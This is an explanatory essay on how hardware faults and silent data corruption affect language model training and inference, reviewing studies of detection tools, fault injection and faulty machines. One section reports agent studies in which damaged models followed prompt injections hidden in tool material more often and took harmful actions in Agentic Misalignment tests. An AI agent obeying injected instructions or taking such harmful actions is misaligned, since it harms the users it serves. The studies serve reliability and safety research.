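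The gap probably exists mainly because the tests were run on different groups of GPUs. All eight of Lei's machines had passed strict stress tests before joining the training cluster. Suppose 100 GPUs are defective and a tool catches 70 of them at the first screening. If the other 30 go into service and engineers later run the same tool on them, it may catch only seven or eight, because the first screening already removed the GPUs with easily found faults. The same tool could then have a catch rate of 70% in one accurate report and about 25% in another.

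The sample of eight is also small, so two out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 65%. The engineers give the 70% figure without explaining how they counted the GPUs that EUD missed, and they could count only those that some other method had found. They also observe that diagnostics for a new type of GPU tend to lag behind the hardware. As the tools improve, a rate measured soon after a launch may not hold a year later.

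Other offline tests did not do much better than EUD. Zheng and colleagues report 20% for GPU-Burn, a popular stress test, and 37.5% for PEPPA-X, a research tool that searches for the inputs that make a program most vulnerable to corruption.

The lower figures are more relevant for GPUs that are serving a model, since these have normally passed a screening. The earlier estimate of eleven defective GPUs in a serving fleet of 10,000 assumed that each test had a 40% chance of catching a fault. At 25%, the average defective GPU would stay in service for 210 days, and the fleet would contain about 19 of them. Even that could be too low, because it assumes that each test has the same chance of catching a fault that earlier tests missed, whereas a fault that the tool never triggers would be missed every time.

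A defective GPU can also pass tests temporarily. The diagnostic tool had already flagged a memory fault in one of the GPUs that Lei and colleagues studied. After a reboot, the GPU passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted data again, and the tool reported the same fault. An operator who reboots and retests a suspect machine could easily return a defective GPU to service.

### When measurement hides the fault

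If the tests miss a fault, engineers can try adding instrumentation, which is extra code that records intermediate results while the GPU does real work. When Zheng and colleagues used heavy instrumentation on defective GPUs with known error rates, the error rates of two of them fell. New problems also appeared, including NaNs that had not occurred in the original run.

Programmers call a fault that changes or vanishes under observation a Heisenbug. The code added to observe the fault alters the timing of operations and the order in which the GPU runs its parallel tasks, so the chip may no longer reach the state in which it makes the error. Computing a fingerprint of the results after every operation also made the program take nearly eight times as long. A GPU that spends most of its time recording data may put less electrical load on its arithmetic circuits, which could be enough to stop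 a weak circuit from failing, though the study did not test this explanation.

Diagnostic tools sometimes leave the machine in a different state. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes a training job that slowed down for no apparent reason. ByteDance's engineers eventually found that EUD had removed a setting that locked the GPUs' clock speed, and the GPUs had been running more slowly ever since.

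## What does corruption during training do to a model?

Large training jobs keep many copies of the model's weights. Each copy sits on its own group of chips, which computes a gradient from its share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients, and each group applies the average to its copy. This keeps the copies identical, but it also spreads an error from one chip to all of them.

Suppose 1,000 groups of GPUs should each compute a gradient entry of 0.001 for some weight, but a defective GPU in one group returns 5. The average is then about 0.006, six times the correct value, and every group uses it to update its copy of the model. Comparing the copies afterwards would not detect the error, because they all contain it. A comparison helps only if the fault occurs after the averaging, while one group is updating its own copy.

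Averaging protects against small errors much better than against huge ones. If a flip in the top exponent bit turns 0.001 into 3 × 10³⁵, dividing by 1,000 still leaves 3 × 10³². The damage also depends on where in the calculation the error starts. A wrong entry in the gradient for a layer's weights goes straight into the average. A wrong value in a layer's output, or in the gradient passed from one layer to another, spreads through the rest of that group's calculation before the averaging and can corrupt many gradient entries. In the simulations in *LLM-PRISM*, faults in the weight gradients had little effect on the final model, but faults in layer outputs or in the gradients passed between layers did lasting damage.

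### What the update does with a bad gradient

Most large jobs limit the size of each update through gradient clipping, which multiplies the whole gradient by τ/norm when its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold τ. In the experiments of Altenbernd and colleagues, τ was 1 and the norm was normally about 2, so clipping halved the gradient. If a corrupted entry raises the norm to 100, clipping multiplies everything by 0.01. The correct part of the gradient then has a norm of about 0.02, and nearly all of the update is error.

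If the gradient norm is infinite, the clipping factor τ/∞ is zero, so clipping erases the gradient and the weights move only because of momentum left over from earlier steps. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this on a single GPU and point out that in a large job it would waste a whole step's work by thousands of chips. The norm can be infinite even when every gradient entry is finite, because computing it involves squaring each entry, and in 32-bit arithmetic the square of anything above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ is too large to store.

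The usual update rule, Adam, adds some protection of its own. It keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradient and a running average *v* of the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by roughly

learning rate × *m*/√*v*.

With common settings, a new gradient *g* adds 0.1*g* to *m* and 0.001*g*² to *v*. If *g* is far larger than all the gradients before it, the ratio *m*/√*v* is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2. The weight therefore moves by only about 3.2 learning rates in that step, however large the error, and by about 32 in total as *m* decays. It then learns more slowly than usual, because *v* takes much longer to decay. After a gradient 1,000 times the normal size, the weight initially learns at about a thirtieth of its usual speed, and √*v* takes some 7,000 steps to return to around its normal level. If *g*² overflows to infinity, the weight never moves again. When Altenbernd and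 colleagues switched clipping off, one such fault stalled training entirely.

One bad number can move a weight only by a limited amount, but a fault can move any number of weights at once.

### Crash, spike, drift or nothing

A corrupted training run can crash, produce NaNs, show a spike in the loss, drift to different weights without visible signs, or continue with no lasting effect.

Some corruption causes crashes, which waste time and money but don't put a damaged model into service. Meta describes how a NaN from a few computations on one accelerator spreads to its machine and then to the whole cluster, which can halt the job. Other crashes look like programming mistakes. Zheng and colleagues report a case from ByteDance in which a GPU got a remainder wrong while converting text to numbers. The result pointed past the end of the model's vocabulary table, and the program crashed when it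 tried to read that entry.

Loss spikes are harder to interpret, because healthy training produces them too. ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the third or fourth. It spiked in four of the remaining six, at different steps from the first two. A software bug would normally cause a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware, took the affected machines offline and found a defective GPU. If they had stopped after the third run, they might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

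Corruption that shifts a model gradually is even harder to detect. Zheng and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%. At first, the loss differed from an unaltered run's by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. When they recorded the intermediate results on defective GPUs, the first wrong value appeared long before the loss changed. They estimate that if a fault visibly disturbs the loss only once in 10,000 steps, the job may save ten or more corrupted checkpoints before anyone notices.

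*LLM-PRISM* gives a rough idea of how often each outcome occurs in simulation. Its researchers, several of them at NVIDIA, simulated permanent faults in the circuit design of the H100 GPU and collected over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then trained small language models from scratch in 7,664 runs, replaying such patterns on one of 16 GPUs. The table shows the results for the smaller of the two models, which had 124 million weights. A changed model is one whose perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, ended more than 1% away from normal.

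| Number format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 16-bit | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The paper ranks the 8-bit format as the most resilient because the runs that finished stayed close to normal, even though more runs crashed in this format than in any other. That ranking makes sense if the main concern is a damaged model reaching users, but an operator paying for the cluster might prefer the opposite ranking. The percentages depend on how often the researchers injected faults, so they don't predict what share of real faults would crash a job.

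### Fifteen faulty machines

Simulated faults may differ from real ones. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), from Harvard and Amazon, provides the best evidence on real hardware. The researchers obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they corrupted data. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail only after use in training. The researchers paired each one with a healthy machine and gave both the same model, text and settings. They used a compiler that fixes the order of every operation and confirmed that all the healthy machines produced identical numbers, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

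Errors build on one another during training, so the researchers needed a way to see each one separately. Their first method, computation synchronization, compared the outputs of the faulty and healthy machines after each attention block and each feed-forward block, the two main parts of every layer. It then replaced the faulty machine's output with the healthy machine's, so the next block started from correct input. They did the same in the backward pass through the layers.

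Twelve of the 15 machines made errors under this method. The average share of attention outputs that were wrong ranged from below one in 100 trillion on the mildest machine to 2.9% on the worst. The errors came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct work. On one machine, the wrong values in the backward pass were off by an average factor that reached nearly 10¹³.

The second method, parameter synchronization, let each machine complete a whole training step without correction. The researchers compared the two gradients and then copied the healthy machine's weights onto the faulty one, so both began the next step from the same place. They measured the error as

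‖faulty gradient − correct gradient‖ / ‖correct gradient‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the norm, and took the worst step for each machine. The largest value was 5.1%, and the median across the 15 machines was 0.8%. These are small errors for a method that already estimates its gradients from a limited sample of text. In a job that averaged over 1,000 such machines, the 5.1% error would shrink to about 0.005% of one machine's gradient.

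All 15 machines made at least one error in this test, including the three that had made none in the first. Ma and colleagues suspect that the constant comparing and copying in the first test kept the chips less busy, so faults occurred less often. Their first method may therefore understate the error rates.

Finally, they removed the corrections and trained a model of about 8 billion weights from scratch for 2,500 steps on each pair. The loss curves on the faulty machines were nearly identical to those on the healthy ones, but the weights drifted steadily apart. On one faulty machine, the weights matched those on its healthy partner exactly until the machine made its first error at about step 450, then diverged quickly.

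The growing distance between the weights is good evidence that something differed during training, but it does not reliably indicate damage. The weights moved apart at similar rates on most machines, although some machines made errors millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues infer that the error only triggers the drift. Once two sets of weights differ slightly, they produce slightly different gradients, and the gap widens even if every later calculation is correct. A harmless change in the order of additions could probably start the same process. Altenbernd and colleagues also found that the faults they injected shifted the weights in every run, and that a larger shift did not necessarily mean a higher loss.

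### Fine-tuning, and the model that scored zero

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned the model Mistral-7B on the faulty machines. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower task, in this case answering six sets of multiple-choice questions. For each set, they recorded the model's accuracy and the share of its answers that differed from those of the model fine-tuned on a healthy machine.

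Some difference is normal. To find out how much, the researchers fine-tuned once more on healthy hardware with a new random seed, the number that determines the order in which the model sees its training examples. Changing the seed changes the result but doesn't affect the model's quality. The table leaves out two runs that failed completely.

| Question set | Accuracy, healthy | Accuracy, healthy with new seed | Accuracy, faulty machines | Answers changed by new seed | Most answers changed on a faulty machine |
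|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 89.5% | 89.7–90.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 38.8% | 34.5–38.6% | 56.8% | 42.2% |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 87.9% | 84.2–88.3% | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 86.3% | 83.4–87.1% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 90.3% | 89.9–90.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| RACE | 87.5% | 87.6% | 87.1–88.1% | 10.0% | 7.0% |

On five of the six sets, the new seed changed more answers than any faulty machine did. On ScienceQA, six machines changed more answers than the seed did, but none of them lowered the accuracy. Of the 90 runs on faulty machines, 28 changed no answers, and two machines changed none on any set.

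This suggests that the typical fault changes a model about as much as shuffling its training data, which developers do routinely. However, the comparison uses only one alternative seed, which leaves only two healthy runs for judging normal variation. It also counts how many answers changed but doesn't examine which ones. A new seed and a fault could each change 15% of the answers but have different effects, for instance if the fault's changes were concentrated in one subject.

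The two failed runs came from the same machine, which Ma and colleagues call Node 6. Its models scored zero on CosmosQA and RACE. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so these models had probably stopped giving recognizable answers. On CosmosQA, the cause was a loss spike near the end of fine-tuning. Two other machines had spikes midway through fine-tuning on that dataset, but both models recovered and scored 90.3%. Node 6 produced ordinary models on the remaining four datasets.

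### Unstable training makes it worse

Ma and colleagues saw no loss spikes when training from scratch, possibly because their 2,500-step runs were too short or the model was too small. In follow-up experiments at Amazon, researchers used 12 faulty machines and runs of 5,000 steps to look for the conditions under which faults do more harm.

The effect of corruption depended heavily on the learning rate. At a moderate rate of 0.0005, the worst of the 12 machines finished with a loss only 0.17% above the healthy one. At ten times that rate, training on one machine diverged, meaning that the loss climbed and never came back down, and the number of machines with a clearly worse result rose from zero to five. Yet the higher rate gave the lowest loss on healthy hardware of the three rates tested, so a developer who tunes the learning rate on healthy machines may well choose the setting most vulnerable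 to corruption.

Timing also mattered. When the researchers started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000 and kept the high learning rate, no run diverged, and the worst final loss was 0.05% above normal. The vulnerable steps seem to be the early ones, when the learning rate is still rising. *LLM-PRISM* also found that faults did more damage when they began early. Faults in the last steps carry a different risk, as Node 6 shows, because the model has no time to recover.

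One machine made no errors on the standard model but produced NaNs on a model with wider layers. Skipping the steps that contained a NaN did not prevent the run from diverging after 1,500 steps. The gradients had been growing before the first NaN appeared, and skipping steps did not address that growth. Limiting each gradient entry separately helped in some other runs, but it did not prevent the NaNs and often made training on healthy machines slightly worse.

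### Which bits and which operations matter

Fault injection lets researchers choose where a fault occurs and which bit it affects, which they can't do when studying faults that real hardware produces. Altenbernd and colleagues first found that only the upper exponent bits matter, then injected faults into one matrix multiplication at a time. Faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, hardly affected the final loss. Nearly all the measurable damage came from faults in the backward pass, where the gradient norm jumped from about 2 to values between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity.

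*TrainSDC* corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, in 1% of training steps, and found that some faults in the forward pass caused lasting damage. The most persistent damage came from faults in the attention mechanism, which computes a query, a key and a value for each piece of text. Attention compares queries with keys to decide which other pieces are relevant, then blends the values of those pieces. When the values were corrupted, the loss jumped, but later steps repaired most of the harm. Corrupting the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first, yet left it furthest from normal at the end.

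The proposed explanation is that a step called softmax, which turns the comparisons into percentages, converts even a huge error into a value between 0 and 1. No abnormally large number comes out, so a monitor has little to detect, but the model has used the wrong parts of the text and learns from the result. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one chosen bit in selected operations, far less corruption than flipping four bits in each of 100,000 numbers.

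In the backward pass, *TrainSDC* found that the damage depended less on which part of the model was corrupted than on the size of the gradients. Small gradients have more zeros in their exponent bits, and flipping a zero there enlarges the number. Multiplying the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass enlarges every gradient by the same factor and turns more of those zeros into ones, so a flip is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. The software then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights. In a test with ten corrupted numbers at about every step, this scaling alone removed roughly 98% of the excess loss in a model with about a billion weights.

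The models in these injection studies had at most about 1.3 billion weights, and the largest model in *LLM-PRISM* had 355 million. The largest current models are far bigger. The NaNs Amazon saw with the wider model are a reason to doubt that results from small models apply to them, though those NaNs came from one machine.

### Does training heal itself?

Meta says language model training is self-resilient for "a limited subset" of silent corruptions, but calls this inadequate in most realistic scenarios because the faults persist from one step to the next and their effects build up. *LLM-PRISM* describes a widely held intuition that conflicts with Meta's view. According to this intuition, training can absorb hardware errors because it is noisy by design, clipping limits the worst gradients, and billions of correct calculations dilute a few wrong ones.

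Much of the disagreement is about how often the fault occurs. Altenbernd and colleagues varied the frequency of a fault they knew to be harmful, using a small model that normally reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. With a fault at every step, the loss ended at 7.38. With one step in ten affected it was 4.77, with one in a hundred 4.33, and with one in a thousand 4.30, the same as with no faults. *LLM-PRISM* found a similar pattern, with final perplexity indistinguishable from normal when faults occurred in up to 1% of steps and damage appearing from 5% upwards. A model needs enough fault-free steps between faults to recover.

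In longer runs on models of up to 1.3 billion weights, Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault about every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. After 10,000 steps the models had fallen 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. Repeating suspicious steps prevented almost all of this delay. Google found genuine corruption in about one step in 6,700 while training Gemini 2.5. If Google had left those steps uncorrected and each had set training back 30 to 40 steps, the run would have lost about half a percent of its progress. This estimate is probably too high, because the injected faults were among the most harmful available and averaging did not dilute them.

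On the public evidence, training absorbs most hardware faults, and Meta's phrase "most realistic scenarios" looks too strong. Meta gives no measurements to support it, although its engineers have seen many more faults than they have described. Some runs still go very badly. When *LLM-PRISM* injected a fault at every step in the standard 16-bit format, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the 95th percentile was 192. A model with that perplexity is badly damaged, even though its training run finished without crashing.

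The term "healing" also overstates the recovery, because the loss returns to normal but the weights do not return to what they would have been without the fault. *LLM-PRISM* tested some of its recovered and drifted models on filling in missing words from children's books and on working out what a pronoun refers to. They scored somewhat below fault-free models, even though their perplexity was close to normal. Ma and colleagues found no such general decline in much larger models after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a model with a normal loss has usually lost any ability.

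### Nobody has tested for safety

These studies measured loss, perplexity, distance between weights, agreement on the next token, and accuracy in answering questions. None measured safety behaviour, such as whether a model trained on faulty hardware still refuses harmful requests, or whether it has kept or gained a dangerous ability.

A model with good average accuracy may still be unsafe, because safety depends partly on rare situations that hardly affect an average. When models were fine-tuned on OpenbookQA, faulty machines changed up to 17% of the answers, while accuracy stayed within a few points. Developers also usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in a fairly short stage near the end of training, which is when Node 6's spike did its damage. However, a new seed changes just as many answers, and nobody takes that as a sign that a model has become unsafe. A simple experiment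 could test whether corruption affects refusals. Someone with access to faulty machines could repeat the fine-tuning with refusal training in place of quiz questions, use a dozen seeds on healthy machines for comparison, and count how often each model complies with harmful requests.

Corruption during training at least happens before the evaluation, so the final checkpoint that developers test already includes any changes the fault made to the weights. A model like Node 6's would fail at once, and even a subtly altered model would be tested on its actual behaviour. This protection disappears if developers keep training after the evaluation, or if they test one checkpoint and release a later one on the assumption that the two behave alike.

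## Can a fault after evaluation change how a model behaves?

An evaluation can reveal only damage that exists when it runs. Damage from training is already in the weights that developers test, so their tests can catch it. But if a weight changes in a server's memory a month after release, no test before release could have caught it.

An evaluation can also mislead if the chips that run it are defective. The tests then measure a damaged model, and the healthy replicas that serve the public may behave better or worse than the results suggest.

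The effect of a fault after evaluation depends partly on how long it lasts. In a layer that computes *y* = *Wx*, if the weight *W*ᵢⱼ changes by δ in memory, the output *y*ᵢ changes by δ*x*ⱼ for every token (fragment of text) in every request until the replica reloads its weights. The replica is then consistently running a slightly different model. An arithmetic error changes one *y*ᵢ for one token, and the next calculation may be correct, so it acts more like noise than an edit to the model. A defective circuit that fails every time on certain inputs alters the model almost as consistently as a changed weight does, but one that fails once in 100 million attempts may spoil an occasional answer and leave no pattern.

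### One flipped bit in one answer

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, compared these cases using a fault injector called LLMFI. They tested three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights on 13 sets of questions, nine multiple-choice and four that required a written solution or program. In each trial they flipped one random bit, either in a stored weight or in a number that a layer had just computed. They timed the fault to occur while the model read the prompt, while it produced the first token of its answer, or at a random later token. The model always picked the most likely token, so without a fault it would have given the same answer every time.

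The table shows the average accuracy of the three models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| When the fault began | BoolQ, arithmetic fault | BoolQ, weight fault | HumanEval, arithmetic fault | HumanEval, weight fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Reading the prompt | 82.8% | 82.1% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| First token | 79.5% | 83.1% | 38.5% | 37.4% |
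| A later token | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.0% | 41.9% |

These two sets had the largest average losses, about 4 percentage points for multiple choice and 5 for written answers.

On BoolQ, the first token was the most vulnerable to arithmetic faults, partly because the test is multiple-choice. The first token is the answer, so a fault there can corrupt it directly, and later faults come too late to affect it. The first token also mattered in programming, where everything the model writes afterwards builds on it. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest generating the first token twice as a low-overhead check.

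Faults at later tokens look almost harmless in the table, but some of them probably struck after the model had finished its program. To look more closely, the researchers injected 100 faults at every fourth token between the 4th and the 64th as the model worked on a single maths problem. The model nearly always got the right answer, except when the fault struck at either of two tokens, where accuracy fell by up to 10%. The researchers suspect that the reasoning depends on such tokens, as it would on a number in a calculation but not on a word like "the".

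On programming tasks, a weight fault did more harm than an arithmetic fault because the weight stayed wrong for every later token. The weight-fault results most relevant to a deployed model are for faults that began while the model was reading the prompt, because a weight corrupted in a server's memory is already wrong when the request arrives.

A fault's position in the model mattered less than its timing. On a set of science questions, the smallest model scored between 81.3% and 82.2% when an arithmetic fault struck one of its first 29 blocks of layers, and about 80.3% when the fault struck one of the last three. Later layers can dampen an error from an earlier one, but few or no layers follow the last blocks. Within the final block, the most fragile operation was a multiplication that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. A fault there cut the same model's BoolQ score from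 84.0% to 76.8%.

Accuracy also doesn't capture some changes in behaviour. When faults occurred, the DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese, the two main languages in its training data.

### A small average loss can hide a few broken models

An average loss of one or two points could mean that every fault makes the model slightly worse, or that most faults do nothing and a few ruin it. LLMFI's results for individual bits suggest the second. When an arithmetic fault flipped the top exponent bit while the smallest model was reading a BoolQ prompt, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 62.8%. A random flip in a 16-bit number hits that bit one time in 16, so this bit alone should lower the average by

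(84.0 − 62.8) / 16 ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

The measured loss for random bits was also 1.3 points. The match is partly luck, because the scores for the other bits ranged from 80.5% to 92.9%, and a flipped bit is unlikely to have made the model nine points better. But it fits the earlier evidence from training, where only the upper exponent bits had measurable effects.

Sun, Coalson and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (2025), with over 13 million injected faults. Scores fell by an average of 2.28% relative to the score without faults. The largest drop was 13.09% on school maths problems, for Qwen2.5-7B with two flipped bits in one weight.

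Most of the accuracy loss in that worst case was probably obvious to anyone reading the output. Sun and colleagues separated distorted answers, which repeat themselves or make no sense, from subtly wrong ones. With flipped weights, 13.28% of the maths answers were distorted, almost the same as the loss in accuracy. The study found that the highest two bits caused most of the distortion, and a random pair of bits in a 16-bit weight includes the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time. Arithmetic faults distorted only about 1% of answers.

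The researchers also report that in most cases the majority of wrong answers were subtly wrong. Such errors would be more worrying for safety than obvious ones, because fluent mistakes are harder to notice. However, the researchers counted every incorrect answer, including answers to questions that the model would have got wrong on a healthy chip. The subtly wrong group therefore includes the model's ordinary mistakes, and its size is weak evidence of how often a fault causes a plausible error.

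The risk depends considerably on the number format. Flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.02 into about 1,300 in the standard 16-bit format, but into about 7 × 10³⁶ in bfloat16. Both teams found bfloat16 the most vulnerable format they tested. When Sun and colleagues converted a model to 8-bit or 4-bit whole numbers, flipped bits barely affected its performance, because no single flip could make a weight enormous. Compressing a model this way for serving therefore makes it less vulnerable to later flips.

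Model size did not seem to matter among the five related models Sun and colleagues tested, which had 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Letting a model reason step by step helped, because the model sometimes corrected itself before giving a final answer.

The evidence on mixture-of-experts models is less consistent. Huang and colleagues found them more robust to flipped weights, because a damaged expert often goes unused. Sun and colleagues found them slightly more fragile on multiple-choice questions and more robust on written answers. A fault in the router, the small component that picks the experts, changed which ones were picked 79% of the time, and about half of those changes altered the text. But the average quality of the translations fell by only about 2%.

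### Agents with a damaged weight

None of these experiments measured safety. The first study to measure it in a model with random hardware faults appears to be one on agents, which are programs in which a language model uses tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. In an agent, a wrong output can lead to a wrong action, although the agent may also detect the mistake and correct it.

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks, using an intact model in more than 2,400 runs and a damaged one in more than 4,300. For each run with a damaged model, they picked one weight at random, flipped two of its bits and left them flipped until the run ended. The three models, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B, have about 27 to 30 billion weights each.

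Many of the failures were easy to see. In 11.3% of the damaged runs on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, Qwen3.6 repeated a single token until it reached its limit, and no agent recovered from this. The model recovered from about a quarter of its badly formatted tool calls, either by noticing that nothing had happened or by rereading the tool's instructions. On HomeBench, a test of controlling home devices, its accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4% and its average output grew by 51%. Endless repetition accounted for nearly all the extra text across the three tests, so an operator might notice this kind of fault by monitoring the length of answers.

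Other damaged models stayed fluent but made less obvious mistakes. One misread a number, another changed a payment for no reason, and a third reported a problem to the wrong place.

AgentDojo tests security with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent follows them. Rubey and colleagues compared only pairs of runs in which the agent had completed the user's task correctly, so that a broken model would not count as a safe one. Another test, Agentic Misalignment, has a model make consequential decisions on its own and records whether it takes a harmful action. A classifier provides a second measure by labelling the behaviour as harmful or not.

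| Model | Attack success, intact → damaged | Harmful actions, intact → damaged | Judged harmful by classifier, intact → damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% → 32.5% | 33.3% → 42.2% | 38.9% → 46.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% → 3.0% | 5.6% → 3.4% | 11.1% → 6.7% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% → 49.7% | 5.6% → 4.5% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

On average, random faults barely changed how often prompt injection succeeded. Harmful actions became more common in one of the three models and less common in the other two.

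The averages could still hide individual faults that matter. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had let a prompt injection succeed against Qwen3.6 and ran the same damaged model on all the AgentDojo tasks. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%. On tasks involving the workplace chat program Slack, the rate rose from 57% to 92%. The damaged model completed 58% of users' tasks, compared with 56% before, so an operator who checked only whether it was still useful would have found nothing wrong.

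### How strong is the evidence from agents?

The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result cannot show how common such faults are. That choice biases the measured rise less, because they measured it on the full set of tasks, not just the run that drew their attention. If the first failure had been due to chance, the other tasks would probably have shown no change.

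Chance is harder to rule out as the cause of the 12-point rise. The paper doesn't say how many tasks the replay covered, but the study had only 218 across all three tests. The margin of error would be about 13 points either way with 100 tasks, and about 9 with 200. It may be narrower, since both versions of the model attempted the same tasks. The jump on the Slack tasks is large, but that subset stood out only after the results were in.

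In the same study, Qwen3.8 completed 51% of the AgentDojo tasks when intact and 57% when damaged. Flipping random bits is unlikely to improve a model, so a six-point difference between runs can probably arise by chance. Even without damage, a model's answers can change significantly with the number of GPUs, their version or the number of requests processed together, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In models that reason at length, a tiny rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning. Running the intact model a dozen times, along with a dozen damaged models chosen without looking at their results, would show whether a 12-point difference is unusual.

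The figures for harmful actions are weaker still. The rates for intact models are all multiples of one in 18, which suggests that each is based on 18 runs or a small multiple of that. The rates for damaged models are consistent with about 90 runs. With 18 intact runs and 90 damaged runs, the nine-point increase for Qwen3.6 has a margin of error of about 24 points. Even with 54 intact runs, the margin would be about 16 points. The increase could easily be due to chance, and so could the decreases in the other two models. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation.

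The flat average success rate for prompt injection is only mildly reassuring. If one fault in ten raised the rate by 12 percentage points and the rest had no effect, the average would rise by 1.2 points, which a study of this size could easily miss. An operator would also need many test prompts to notice a change of that size in a single replica.

All these studies flip bits at random, and deliberately chosen flips can do far more harm than random ones.

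### Which of these faults would stay silent?

Sun's and Rubey's teams both flipped two bits in one weight because ECC cannot correct a double-bit error. But ECC can usually detect one, so this fault would seldom go undetected while the weight was in the memory of a GPU with working ECC.

A wrong weight can still go unreported if a bit flips on its way into memory, if the ECC itself fails, or if more than two bits flip in one word. A defective processor may also write a wrong weight while converting the file to another number format, and ECC then protects the wrong value.

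Some hardware has little protection. Huang and colleagues note that some GPUs, and some memories on GPUs, lack full ECC. Chen, Tan and colleagues, in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, note that old or low-powered devices often lack it too. This matters more for people who run downloaded models on their own machines than for large data centres.

In most of these cases, one flipped bit would go undetected just as two would, and is probably more common. In LLMFI's tests on the smallest model, the average score across all 13 question sets was 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.9% with two. Studies that always flip two bits therefore probably overstate the harm of a typical silent flip.

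ECC makes no difference for arithmetic faults, and the injected faults may be too mild to represent them. Sun and colleagues allowed one error per answer, which is reasonable for a stray particle, but a defective GPU can make errors repeatedly within the same answer. On the worst machine that Ma and colleagues tested in training, 2.9% of attention outputs were wrong. Serving a model from such a machine would cause far more corruption than any of these experiments injected.

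The pattern of the errors is also uncertain. Tung and colleagues note that fault-injection software relies on hypothetical patterns of corruption. In their own circuit simulations, errors tended to affect groups of results that the GPU computes together rather than a single number. But about half of the corrupted values became zero, which is usually less disruptive than a huge number. It is hard to say which effect matters more, because nobody seems to have run a safety test on a model served from a GPU known to be defective.

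### How many replicas contain a defective chip?

If a fraction *q* of chips is defective and the defects are independent, a replica of *n* chips contains at least one defective chip with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

At Meta's rate of one in a thousand, this gives 0.8% for a replica of eight chips and 6.2% for a replica of 64. Screening before deployment should lower these figures, unless Meta's rate already excludes chips that failed screening. The table also includes the earlier rough estimates for a serving fleet whose operator tests each GPU every 60 days.

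| Assumption | Defective chips per 10,000 | Replica of 8 | Replica of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's rate, before screening | 10 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Each test catches every fault | 3 | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Each test has a 40% chance of catching a fault | 11 | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| Each test has a 25% chance of catching a fault | 19 | 1.5% | 11.5% |

If requests are spread evenly, these percentages are also the share of requests that go to a replica with a defective chip. They do not depend on the size of the service. At Meta's rate, a company with 1,000 replicas of 64 chips each would have about 62 affected replicas, and the chance that a single replica used for evaluation was affected would also be 6.2%.

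Most requests that reach a defective chip would still get a normal answer, since the chip works normally most of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a defective chip spoils one answer in 1,000. Hardware faults would then cause about 62 wrong answers per million in a fleet of 64-chip replicas, and about eight per million in a fleet of eight-chip replicas. The model's ordinary mistakes would be far more common.

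A flipped weight affects far fewer replicas at a time, as far as anyone can tell, but it affects every answer from its replica. If the flip were like the one that Rubey and colleagues replayed, users of that replica would have a less secure agent for hours or weeks, depending on how often the operator reloads the weights. We cannot calculate the probability of this in the same way because no one has published a rate for silent flips in the weights of deployed models.

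### No measured case in production

No operator appears to have published a measured case in which a faulty chip changed a deployed language model's answers. Meta warns that corruption during inference can bypass policies on privacy or integrity, but gives no example. The warning is plausible because a company that uses a model to enforce such a policy relies on the model's output being correct.

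The most detailed public record of failures in model serving comes from Microsoft. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classifies 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. About 60% were failures of the software that runs the models, mostly timeouts and exhausted resources. Infrastructure caused 20%, and about a fifth of those involved faulty machines. Another 16% came from configuration mistakes, which in about five cases made the model return invalid output. The classification has no category for silent data corruption.

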